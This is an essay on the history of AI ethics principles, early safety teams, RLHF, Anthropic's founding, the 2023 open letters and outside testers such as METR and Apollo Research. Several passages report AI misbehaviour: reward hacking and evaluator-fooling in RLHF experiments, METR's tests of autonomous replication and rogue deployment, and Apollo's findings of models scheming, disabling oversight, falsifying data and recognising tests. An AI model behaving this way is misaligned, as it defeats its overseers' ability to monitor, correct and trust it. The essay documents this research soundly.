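Several groups of researchers tried to find out whether these documents amounted to a consensus. Zeng and colleagues did this largely by computer. They chose keywords for ten topics, used a language program to add words of similar meaning, and checked which topics each of the 27 lists mentioned. Companies wrote more about collaboration and less about privacy and security than other drafters. Governments mentioned accountability significantly less often than academic and non-profit drafters. The method is quick, but it can confuse different uses of a word. The reviewers point out that "race" means competition in the Asilomar principles and ethnicity in a list from a federation of trade unions.

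Jobin and colleagues read their documents instead. They went through four online collections, ran six Google searches, followed up citations and kept adding documents until 23 April 2019. Of the 84 they found, 88% appeared after 2016. Two researchers then sorted the relevant passages under 11 principles. Fjeld and colleagues covered 36 documents and found eight common themes. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023), the largest of these reviews, summarises their results.

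| Principle | Jobin and colleagues (84 documents) | Fjeld and colleagues (36 documents) |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 87% | 94% |
| Fairness or justice | 81% | 100% |
| Avoiding harm, or safety | 71% | 81% |
| Responsibility or accountability | 71% | 97% |
| Privacy | 56% | 97% |

No principle appears in all 84 documents. Jobin and colleagues found sustainability in only 14 of them, dignity in 13 and solidarity in six. The large difference for privacy shows how much the results depend on which documents are chosen and how broad the categories are. Fjeld and colleagues left out texts on neighbouring fields such as robotics and data science, which may have made their sample more uniform.

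The percentages also overstate the agreement, because a document counts towards "transparency" whatever its drafters wanted people to disclose. Some wanted the source code disclosed, others the system's limitations or the investments behind it. Non-profits and data protection offices mainly proposed audits, whereas companies tended to suggest technical solutions. If an AI system refuses someone a loan, for example, one lender might publish the system's source code, and another might tell the applicant that her income was too low. Both lenders could claim to be transparent, though only the second has told her something she can use.

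Drafters disagreed just as much about responsibility. Documents variously assign it to developers, designers, institutions or the industry as a whole, and some drafters thought that AI itself should be accountable much as a human is. On privacy, Corrêa and colleagues cite a contrast that Fjeld and colleagues found between two official documents. According to a Chinese white paper, AI may be used to obtain more information about people than they have consented to share, while an Indian strategy paper states that the population must understand enough to give effective consent.

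Principles can conflict even when everybody agrees on their meaning. Jobin and colleagues give the example of a developer who needs larger and more diverse datasets to make a system less biased. Giving people more control over their data may make such datasets harder to assemble. Lists of principles rarely establish which one takes priority.

Clarke (2019), in *Principles for AI*, measured how much each list leaves out. He compiled 50 principles from 30 documents on AI and related technologies, then counted how many each list reflects "at least modestly". The Asilomar principles scored 11 and those of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, scored five. A list with a low score may concentrate on what matters most, but a developer who follows only that list may ignore most of what the other drafters wanted.

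### Who is missing from the count

The share of documents from non-profits depends on how the reviewers grouped the drafters. Zeng and colleagues put 13 of their 27 lists, or 48%, in a group for academia, non-profits and non-governmental organisations, against ten from industry and four from governments. Jobin and colleagues gave non-profit organisations a separate category, which held only 8.3% of the documents. The group of 13 also includes professional societies and a trade union federation, so the lower figure in Jobin and colleagues' review does not show that the non-profit share fell between the two reviews.

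All the samples lean towards rich countries. The United States and the United Kingdom produced 34 of the 84 documents in the review by Jobin and colleagues, and no African or South American country produced one on its own. Rich countries' output only partly explains this imbalance, because the reviewers accepted only documents in English, German, French, Italian and Greek. They would have missed an Argentine or Brazilian list available only in Spanish or Portuguese, and they acknowledge that their sample may be biased towards English.

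Corrêa and colleagues set out to correct this. They collected 200 documents from 37 countries on six continents, and they could read Spanish and Portuguese as well as English, French and German. They identified at least 17 recurring principles and published their data so that others could check the work. One team member reviewed everyone's classifications to make them consistent, but this meant that one person's judgement affected all 200. The team still could not read documents available only in Chinese, Japanese, Arabic or Hindi.

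Their sample also overlaps with the earlier ones. They started from AlgorithmWatch's inventory of 167 documents and from 90 on the platform that Zeng and colleagues had built. Because the reviews cover many of the same texts, their similar results are weaker evidence of a global consensus than four surveys with separate samples would be.

More recent guidelines, at least in medicine, don't seem to come from a much wider range of countries. *AI Through Ethical Lenses* examined eight guidelines for AI in healthcare. Intergovernmental organisations issued two, and the other six came from high-income countries.

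### The comparison with medicine

Even complete agreement on principles would not show that anyone follows them. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, makes the most detailed case for doubting their effect. The AI lists closely resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics (respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice), which have strongly influenced how doctors train and work. He argues that the medical principles work because of four features of medicine that AI development lacks.

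Doctors and patients both want the patient to be well, and doctors have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to put the patient's interests first. The employees of an AI company owe their main duty to its shareholders, and a person assessed by an insurer's AI system may not even be a customer of the company that built it. Hospitals also have to watch their budgets, but Mittelstadt argues that strict regulation protects patients from the effects of this pressure and that no comparable framework existed for AI.

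Medicine also has a long professional history. The American Medical Association's first code, published in 1847, dealt only with professional conduct, and later versions added duties such as respect for patients' autonomy. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 was a response to Nazi experiments on human beings, and the Belmont Report of 1978 was a response to the Tuskegee study and other abusive research in the United States. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no shared tradition of this kind.

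If medicine needed more than a century to turn a narrow code into detailed ethics, the vague lists of AI principles from 2017 could be an early stage of the same process. But the American reforms also took an act of Congress, the National Research Act of 1974, so the medical history hardly shows that principles mature by themselves.

Medicine also differs in having proven methods for putting principles into practice. Ethics committees and professional boards decide difficult cases, and their decisions guide later ones. AI developers have to work out for themselves what a word like "fair" requires. For example, a bank could approve the same proportion of applicants from two ethnic groups, or it could apply the same income threshold to everyone. If average incomes differ between the groups, it usually cannot do both, and a principle of fairness does not settle which to choose. Mittelstadt argues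 that agreement on the principle therefore supports neither rule, and that each needs its own justification.

Finally, doctors are accountable for negligence, which can lead to a malpractice suit and the loss of their licence to practise. Professional bodies such as IEEE and the ACM can at most expel a member, who can still write software because most countries don't require a licence for the job. Mittelstadt suggests licensing the developers of high-risk systems, such as police face recognition.

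Mittelstadt's argument is a good reason not to expect voluntary principles to work on their own, but they could still help to create the features that AI development lacks. He accepts this, writing that if a unified legal framework with clear duties towards users were to emerge from AI ethics, the approach "could be deemed successful". The EU's AI Act partly meets this test, because some of its requirements go back to the ethics guidelines of 2019. However, it does not require developers to put users' interests first, as doctors must do for their patients.

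### An experiment with software developers

The best-known direct test of a code of ethics is *Does ACM's code of ethics change ethical decision making in software development?* (2018). McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill gave 11 short scenarios, each requiring an ethical decision at work, to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. They told some participants to consider the ACM code when deciding and compared their answers with a control group's. They found no effect among either the students or the professionals.

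This result is disappointing for anyone who hopes that publishing a code will change behaviour, but it has several possible explanations. Participants in the control group may already have known roughly what the code contains, in which case the reminder gave the others little new information. The decisions were hypothetical, so nobody risked a deadline or a job. A sample of 168 people can also miss a small effect. The experiment tested one general code for computing, shown to individuals once, so it could not measure whether a list of AI principles changes a company's procedures or helps an employee who wants to object to a project.

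However, the experiment's result is consistent with a meta-analysis that Mittelstadt cites, which combined the results of earlier studies on codes in many kinds of organisation. It found that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only when organisations actively enforced them and made them part of their culture. Reading a code in a survey, as participants in the experiment did, involves no enforcement.

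Research on AI developers has similar findings. *Ethics of AI*, a review of 27 academic studies up to early 2021, found that vague principles and a lack of ethical knowledge were among the main obstacles to adopting AI ethics. It also describes case studies by Vakkuri and colleagues, who concluded that developers were not yet putting the principles into practice. The developers did consider the social impact of their systems, and some practices that the principles recommend, such as documentation, were common. But it is hard to attribute the documentation to the principles, since programmers have other reasons to document their work.

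The later Stanford HAI survey, in which few business leaders named the OECD's principles as an influence, also suggests that guidelines had little effect. But it relied on what managers reported and did not compare companies that had adopted principles with those that had not. Such a comparison would be much better evidence than a survey or hypothetical scenarios.

### Ethics washing

Some critics go further and argue that companies benefit from principles because the principles change so little. They call this "ethics washing". In their account, a company publishes a list of principles, politicians conclude that the industry is dealing with the problem, and a binding law comes later or not at all.

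Clarke describes the lists of 2016 to 2019 as part of a concerted effort to "calm the public's nerves" when suppliers and users of AI were worried about regulation. He adds that the documents impose no obligations and that most of their drafters had an interest in developing or using AI. He excludes lists by public-interest advocates from this account of the motives. Mittelstadt is a little more cautious about motives. He reports the charge that many initiatives are "mere virtue signalling" and finds it difficult to dismiss. He also argues that companies' promises give policymakers "a reason not to pursue new regulation", so a company can delay a law by publishing principles it sincerely believes in.

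The charge is plausible for some companies, but the evidence is mostly circumstantial. It rests on timing, vague wording and the fact that companies had something to gain. Neither Clarke nor Mittelstadt shows that legislators relied on the principles when deciding to wait, which would be needed to establish that the principles delayed a particular law.

The criticism that ethics guidelines were a way to avoid regulation fits the non-profit documents badly. The drafters in Montreal and Toronto and at The Public Voice all asked governments to legislate. An industry that wanted to avoid regulation would have had little reason to promote the Toronto Declaration, which calls for binding laws and sanctions against those responsible for discrimination. Politicians could still have used these documents as an excuse to wait, but that would have contradicted the texts' recommendations.

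Governments also took up the principles. *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) had combined several earlier lists into one framework. According to Mittelstadt, the OECD and the European Commission's expert group later endorsed the finding that AI principles were converging on those of medical ethics. Forty-two countries adopted the OECD's principles in May 2019. The Commission's group chose respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and "explicability", meaning that AI systems should be understandable and accountable. Some of the agreement arose because the same people worked on several documents. Raja Chatila, Virginia Dignum and Francesca Rossi, for example, helped write *AI4People* and served on the executive committee of IEEE's initiative.

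In its 2021 recommendation, UNESCO recognised that ethical principles can help governments develop "legal norms". *Applying ethics to AI in the workplace* reports that Australia's federal government and several states adopted an ethics framework that researchers and officials had published in April 2019. But a government can adopt a framework without developers changing what they do, and the Australian framework was partly the government's own work.

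The Public Voice proposed a ban on scoring citizens in 2018, and the AI Act of 2024 prohibits certain kinds of social scoring, by companies as well as public authorities. The European legislators may not have taken the idea from The Public Voice, since China's plans for a social credit system had alarmed many people by then. Still, a non-profit's list contained a prohibition precise enough for a law six years before the law existed. Principles that only endorsed fairness or transparency left legislators with far more to decide.

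## The first safety teams, 2016 to 2022

AI laboratories began employing people to work on safety around 2016, when DeepMind and OpenAI each had a handful. Their best-known joint result was a way of training AI systems on human judgements, which OpenAI later used to train ChatGPT. OpenAI's safety staff also helped build GPT-3, and several of them left after a dispute with the organisation's leaders and founded Anthropic in 2021. In 2021 and 2022, other researchers set up non-profit groups to study problems they thought companies and universities were neglecting.

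### Small teams at DeepMind and OpenAI

In November 2016 Business Insider reported that DeepMind had hired Victoria Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega for its AI safety group. It could not establish when the group had started. Krakovna had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which held its Asilomar conference in January 2017, so there was some overlap between the people who wrote principles and those who took the first safety jobs.

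OpenAI's team was even smaller. Dario Amodei, a physicist by training, joined from Google in mid-2016. In Wiblin's *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017), he described a safety team of himself and Paul Christiano, with a third person due to start within weeks. OpenAI had about 55 staff at the time.

OpenAI approached Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, about funding for safety research. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), the grantmaker responded with $30 million over three years and a plan for its director, Holden Karnofsky, to join OpenAI's board and help oversee safety and governance. It also disclosed that Karnofsky lived in the same house as Amodei and Christiano and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, ties that made him hardly an independent judge of the safety team's work.

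Open Philanthropy argued that if powerful AI arrived soon, a leading laboratory would have far more influence than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, Hoffman objected that OpenAI was probably not working on problems relevant to superintelligence and would draw attention and money away from groups that were. The disagreement came up again when Amodei and his colleagues founded Anthropic.

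### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

Many AI researchers in 2016 did not want to discuss long-term risks at all. Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, recalled how often speakers at that summer's White House symposia on AI insisted on discussing only short-term issues. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, tried to get around this resistance. They wrote about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design, and chose problems that researchers could study with the systems of the time. They illustrated five such problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

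- **Negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- **Reward hacking:** the robot gets a reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight:** the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask people about every object.
- **Safe exploration:** while trying out ways to mop, the robot puts a wet mop into an electrical socket.
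- **Distributional shift:** the robot applies habits from the office in a factory, where they are dangerous.

A robot carrying a box across a room shows why the first problem is hard. Suppose its designer gives it 10 points for delivering the box and subtracts one for every second it takes. The direct route takes four seconds and breaks a vase, while a detour around the vase takes six. The robot earns six points for the direct route and four for the detour, so it learns to break the vase. A five-point penalty for breaking the vase would fix this, but the designer would then need a penalty for every other object in the building.

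A more general solution is to penalise any change to the room. But then the robot would also resist changes that people make, perhaps by putting back a cup that someone has picked up. The designer could instead penalise only differences from how the room would have looked if the robot had done nothing. This works only if doing nothing is safe. A robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box, for example, may drop it.

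Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising the robot for its influence over its surroundings, measured by how precisely its actions control what happens next. By that measure, a button that cuts the electricity to a million houses gives the robot very little influence, because the robot can only press it or leave it alone. The penalty might even encourage the robot to smash the vase immediately, because that would remove its power to smash it later. They presented all these ideas as starting points for research.

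The list was also meant to win support. In a conversation between Anthropic's co-founders that the company published, one called the paper "almost a kind of political project" and remembered talking to 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing it. The same co-founder thought that the paper had not chosen "the right problems" but that the consensus had mattered. The Asilomar principles came about in a similar way, but researchers who accepted the paper's argument could start experiments right away.

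*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still used the five problems to introduce the subject, and noted that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues had since extended the list to include monitoring and AI's effects on wider systems.

### Learning from human preferences

In 2017 the two teams published a joint method for a problem behind several of the five, which is that people often cannot write down what they want. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. It is hard to define a good scrambled egg in terms of the robot's sensor readings, but almost anyone can judge which of two attempts went better. Their method repeats three steps:

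1. The AI system acts in a game or simulation, at first more or less at random.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. The AI system then trains to earn as much of the predicted reward as possible.

The reward model scores each moment of a clip and adds up the scores. If clips A and B have totals R(A) and R(B), it estimates the probability that a person will prefer A as

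exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

The probability is 50% when the totals are equal and about 73% when they are 2 and 1. The researchers adjusted the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because evaluators make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.

The system needed far more practice than anyone could watch, but with the reward model, people had to judge less than 1% of it. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour, while the robot went through about 70 hours of simulated practice. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward for backflips by hand, but it produced a less elegant flip.

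The results on Atari video games were mixed. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) reported in *Learning through human feedback* that the system became better than humans at the driving game Enduro but failed completely at a couple of others, such as Breakout. When people stopped giving feedback early in training on Pong, the system learned to hit the ball back and forth endlessly instead of winning points.

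In the most worrying failure, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved between the object and the camera. It only appeared to be holding the object, but the evaluators approved. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth. They could do so only because they had noticed the trick, and a more capable system might find tricks that its evaluators miss.

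### From backflips to ChatGPT

OpenAI later applied the same method, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to language models. A newly trained language model only continues a text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. To make ChatGPT, OpenAI first trained a model on example conversations that people had written. People then ranked different answers to the same prompt. OpenAI trained a reward model on these rankings, then trained the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. By 2023 most developers used the method for their chatbots, according to Amodei in Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023).

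Supporters of RLHF can point out that it gave developers a practical way to make a model follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. It also gave safety researchers a reason to want larger models. One Anthropic co-founder called RLHF "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because smaller models weren't smart enough for it to work.

Critics see the same history as evidence that safety research accelerated AI development. RLHF made language models useful to ordinary people, which brought in customers and investment and left less time to solve harder problems. How strong this criticism is depends on how soon developers would have made good chatbots without RLHF. If training on example conversations would have worked almost as well, the safety teams did little to speed up development, but they also contributed less to chatbots' good behaviour than supporters think.

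Another objection is that RLHF rewards whatever evaluators approve of, as the robot hand showed. OpenAI acknowledged in 2017 that the method was only as good as the evaluator's sense of what looks correct. This matters little when a chatbot writes a birthday poem, but much more when a model writes a long computer program that the evaluator doesn't fully understand, because the model isn't penalized for faults the evaluator misses.

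### GPT-3 and the founding of Anthropic

In January 2020, OpenAI researchers, including Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, reported that language models improve predictably with scale. A model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, fell by about 5% with each doubling of the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), as long as data and computing power kept pace. GPT-3 followed in May, with more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2.

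According to an Anthropic co-founder, the research on scaling was part of the safety team's work because forecasts of AI progress would help people take safety seriously. But the forecasts were just as useful to anyone who wanted to build a product, since they suggested that spending more money would reliably produce a better model. OpenAI already had a reason to look for products, because in 2019 it had set up a for-profit arm and taken $1 billion from Microsoft. Soon after presenting GPT-3, it launched its first commercial product, which was paid access to its models.

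OpenAI (2020) announced Amodei's departure on 29 December. It expected his new project to focus "less on product development and more on research", and also announced a reorganisation to integrate research, product and safety more closely. Amodei told Fortune in 2023 that the people who left with him believed that models would keep improving with more computing power, but that computing power alone would not give them good values.

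These beliefs do not fully explain the split, because OpenAI's leaders also said they cared about both scale and safety. In later interviews, Amodei put more emphasis on trust. The Decoder reported that in one of them he said others at the top had made the key decisions about governance, safety studies and releases, even though he led the GPT-3 project. He also said he had lost confidence in their sincerity. According to Business Today (2026), he asked in June 2026 why anyone would argue with people when "you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them".

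Amodei now runs a competitor of OpenAI, so he has an interest in presenting the split as principled. A Wall Street Journal account that To Vima republished in 2026, based on interviews with people at both companies, also describes quarrels about power and credit. Amodei had kept OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, off the language model project, and he felt that Sam Altman played down Amodei's role. When Altman asked him to stay, Amodei demanded to report directly to the board and refused to work with Brockman. These motives are compatible with a concern for safety, because someone who wants to delay a risky release needs the authority to do so.

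One of Anthropic's founders recalled being unsure whether more AI laboratories would be good for the world, and arguing for a non-profit that would do only safety research. "Confronting the constraints" changed this founder's mind, and another founder mentioned that AI had come to require a lot of capital. They set Anthropic up in 2021 as a public benefit corporation. According to *Anthropic*, by Guo, Ao and colleagues, 14 other researchers eventually left OpenAI to join Dario Amodei there, among them Daniela Amodei, Kaplan, McCandlish and Chris Olah, a lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

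Anthropic's founders expected rivals to copy its precautions if it showed that a laboratory could be both safe and commercially successful. They called this a "race to the top". But a new laboratory can also intensify the ordinary competitive race, which developers were supposed to avoid under Asilomar principle 5. Before leaving OpenAI, Amodei had written a memo proposing that the ideal AI company would be 75% devoted to the public good and 25% to the market. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* that by February 2026 Amodei was admitting that Anthropic struggled to balance safety with commercial pressure.

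In December 2022 Anthropic published "constitutional AI", one of its first well-known results, which made written principles part of training. A copy of the model checks answers against a list of principles, and the developer trains the model on the verdicts. Amodei complained that under RLHF, a model's values are the average of what thousands of evaluators prefer, and nobody can easily say why it gave a particular answer. Anthropic drew its principles from sources as different as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. These principles directly affected how a model behaved, whereas developers had often signed earlier ones without changing their products. However, Anthropic chose the list itself, and a model can still misapply a principle.

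OpenAI had to rebuild its own alignment team. Christiano, who had led it, left in early 2021, and commenters on the forum thread *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* wondered how much alignment research remained at the company. Leike moved from DeepMind to lead the team.

### Non-profit research groups

Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021 to work on aligning future AI systems with human interests. He was concerned about systems that have information the people judging them lack. ARC's first report, in December 2021, described an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the evaluators approve, even though the system may have information showing that the diamond is gone. ARC wanted a training method that would make the system report such information. The problem is the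 same as with the robot hand, except that people may not notice the trick. ARC also began testing other organizations' models, and that project later became the independent evaluator METR.

Redwood Research, also founded in 2021, chose more practical work. Its founders wanted to use existing models to practice techniques that more dangerous ones might require. Open Philanthropy supported it with more than $9.4 million, according to Longterm Wiki. In its first large project, Redwood tried to build a filter that would almost never let a language model continue a story by having someone get hurt. Contractors searched for passages that fooled the filter, and the researchers trained the filter on those passages. Afterwards the contractors needed about twice as long to find a new failure, but they still found them. Such failures might be acceptable in a chatbot, but Redwood was practicing for situations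 in which a single one could be catastrophic.

The two groups founded in 2022 gave reasons more to do with the research field as a whole. Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang started the Center for AI Safety to reduce "societal-scale risks" from AI. They thought too few researchers were working on such risks, so the centre did its own studies and also trained and supported other researchers. Adam Gleave and Karl Berzins founded FAR AI for projects that need more engineers and computing power than a university group usually has but are not commercial enough for a company.

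These groups could choose their research questions without having to serve a product, but they had no say over what the large developers released. Their field was also very small. By one estimate, about 400 people worldwide worked full-time on AI safety in 2022, about 300 of them on technical research.

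## Open letters and outside testing groups after ChatGPT, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 less than four months later. Until then, people who worried about advanced AI had mostly talked to one another. In 2023, two non-profits appealed to a much wider audience, and several groups outside the AI companies began testing the most capable models. The appeals did not stop any developer from training a model. The testing groups gained considerable access to models, but the developers largely decided how much they got.

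News coverage of AI's failures also grew. The AI Incident Database, which collects cases where AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded fewer than 100 a year until 2022 but 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Its editors rely heavily on journalists, so the increase reflects more news coverage as well as more harm.

### The pause letter

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, called on all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter was dated 22 March 2023, eight days after the release of GPT-4. Laboratories and independent experts were to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The protocols were meant to ensure that systems following them were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

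The Institute quoted its own Asilomar principle that people should plan for and manage advanced AI with commensurate care, and complained that this "is not happening". Thousands of people had signed the principles by then, so the Institute was admitting that signatures had not been enough. It also quoted OpenAI's remark that independent review before training might "at some point" be important, and said that point "is now".

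The demand was far more specific than anything in the Asilomar principles, but it still had gaps. The Institute did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a measure. OpenAI had not published that figure for GPT-4, so a rival could not have known exactly where the limit lay. The Institute wanted the pause to be "verifiable" but did not explain how anyone would verify it. It also said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. This resembled the enforcement provision of a rule, but no government had agreed to it.

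Kahn (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March. The number reached 27,565 by 5 May and later 31,810. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, signed after advising on the text. Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Yi Zeng, who had led the drafting of the Beijing principles, also signed. The prominent signatories included three DeepMind researchers but not the heads of DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Some early names were false because the letter circulated on social media before the Institute was ready to check them.

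An earlier Future of Life Institute letter, on autonomous weapons, has 34,378 signatures, so these numbers are weaker evidence of a new public mood than they seem. The difference by 2023 was that millions of people had used the technology in question and politicians were looking for ways to respond to it.

No leading developer paused. Musk launched a new AI company, xAI, the same year. The Institute thought that the laboratories might privately welcome a pause but that they feared losing ground to competitors. Asilomar principle 5 had left this problem unsolved. A joint pause would have removed that fear only if each laboratory trusted the others to keep to it.

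Critics also worried that other countries would catch up during the pause. The Future of Life Institute replied that six months was too short for that, but conceded that the new regulators, audits and liability rules it wanted would take longer to set up. The pause would therefore probably have ended before most of them existed. The institute hoped the proposal would at least "channel the political will", a more modest aim than stopping the training of new models. The letter's effect on political will is difficult to separate from ChatGPT's.

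### The one-sentence statement on extinction

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. The statement was meant to make this easier and to show experts how many of their colleagues shared the concern.

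Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had not been among the pause letter's prominent signatories, but all three signed the extinction statement. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Bill Gates and executives from Microsoft and Google also signed. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), no leader of Meta had signed. The Center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, which avoided the false names that had appeared on the pause letter.

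The statement is addressed to nobody and requires no action, so a chief executive could sign it and still approve a larger training run without contradicting it. This helps explain why the heads of the laboratories signed it. Some of them may also have thought that a careful developer reduces the risk by staying ahead of careless ones.

But the Center had not meant the statement to bind anyone. The statement did well by the Center's own standard, because after May 2023 nobody could dismiss extinction risk as a worry held only outside the industry. Its effect on policy is harder to establish. The British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park that November, and the 28 countries present acknowledged the potential for "catastrophic" harm. But Britain had begun funding an AI safety team in April, before the statement came out, so the statement cannot have started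 that work.

### Do such warnings distract from present harms?

The first footnote in the Institute's pause letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors publicly objected to the letter within days. They argued that AI was already causing harm through companies' decisions, such as exploiting workers and taking other people's data, and that talk of powerful digital minds drew attention away from those responsible. A related complaint was that the warnings served as advertising, because saying a product might end the world makes it sound impressive.

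The Future of Life Institute replied that concerns about present and future harms were not "mutually exclusive". It listed discrimination, misinformation and job losses among the harms it took seriously, and pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act. The Center for AI Safety wrote that it was "crucial" to address the harms people were already suffering. In October 2023 the Institute and Encode Justice, a youth organisation, published a joint letter proposing three US policies to address both present and future harms.

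This reply works better for the pause letter than for the extinction statement. The Institute asked for liability for harm and labels on AI-generated content, which would help people whom AI harms today. A single sentence about extinction offers them nothing. Still, the objection assumes that attention to one kind of risk reduces attention to the other, and neither side produced much evidence about this. It could be true of a particular bill, because legislators have limited time, but false in general if alarm about AI makes them more willing to regulate any of it.

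### METR

The pause letter's demand for independent audits was hard to meet because hardly anyone knew how to perform them. The group with the most experience was a small project at Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center, then called ARC Evals. It admitted on its early homepage that it had not yet completed an evaluation it considered authoritative.

The project was founded out of concern that AI might change the world too quickly for people to "wait and see" whether it was dangerous. It held that if a model brought a significant risk of global catastrophe, the decision to develop or release it "can't lie only with the company that creates it". Beth Barnes, who, like Christiano, had worked at OpenAI, led the project. It became an independent non-profit in December 2023 and took the name METR, for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, according to METR's *Updates*.

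ARC Evals first tested for "autonomous replication", the ability of a model to keep itself running on a rented server, earn money and use it to make more copies of itself. The researchers gave a model one of the tasks involved, such as installing another language model on a server. The model proposed an action, and the researchers carried it out if it was safe and legal, then told the model the result so it could propose the next one. They simulated anything risky. For example, if the model sent an email, a researcher intercepted it and replied as the recipient. When the model got stuck, they made small changes to its instructions to see whether it could then succeed.

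The best public models of the time failed at fairly basic steps. But the researchers had not yet trained the models to overcome their weaknesses, so these failures showed little about what the models could do with such training.

METR has since widened its work to measure how long a task AI agents can complete, judged by the time a skilled person would need, and to study whether agents act against their developers' intentions and whether anyone would notice. Its early homepage listed finding new cybersecurity exploits among the things AI would probably be able to do "at some point". METR has since removed that item from the list, explaining that AI systems can now do it.

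METR's access has also grown. Before releasing GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI answered a checklist of questions. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. For its first Frontier Risk Report, in May 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and unpublished information on how the companies used them.

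METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they run without anyone's knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. This kind of assessment covers models that a company uses internally, which a test just before public release can miss.

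Donors supply most of METR's money. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it accepts large amounts of free model use from the companies. A developer that disliked METR's findings couldn't cut its budget, but could make its work much harder by withdrawing that free use. METR's website lists 27 technical and six operations staff, in addition to its leaders and policy staff.

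Developers also have a legitimate reason to limit access, since secrets can leak through outside testers. METR disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and later probed its systems. It believed they had reached no sensitive information.

### Apollo Research

Apollo Research started in London in May 2023 and focused on whether a model could appear to share its developers' aims while concealing other ones. Apollo Research (2023) called such deception "one of the most important steps in many major catastrophic AI risk scenarios". It planned to study models' behaviour and internal workings, and to serve as an external auditor for the large laboratories.

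Apollo now calls this behaviour "scheming". Its researchers typically give a model a task in which being honest conflicts with a goal, then watch whether it disables oversight, manipulates data or lies about what it did. In December 2024 they found that OpenAI's o1 could scheme in basic ways and sometimes did. They have since also tested models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

The results have become harder to interpret because models increasingly recognise the tests. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* describes its examination of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41–51% of samples Astra also wrote that it might be in a test, and it may behave quite differently when it doesn't suspect one. Apollo had only three days with a near-final version of the model, and concluded that the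 low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment "either way". In February 2026 Apollo had declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

Such candour is valuable in a tester, which makes Apollo's change of legal form in January 2026 more important. Apollo began as a project under another non-profit, Rethink Priorities. Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation because, as a non-profit, it could not meet the growing demand for its work. Venture investors led by the firm 50Y funded the new company, which also sells software for monitoring AI agents. Apollo planned to offer the software first to companies at the frontier of developing or using such agents, so a developer whose model Apollo tests could also buy its software.

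One of the company's three directors must be independent of Apollo and its funders and may put the mission before other considerations. The first to hold this seat is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The other two directors can outvote him, so the safeguard depends a good deal on his willingness to object publicly. Accountants also take fees from the companies they audit, but they face professional rules and liability that testers of AI models mostly do not.

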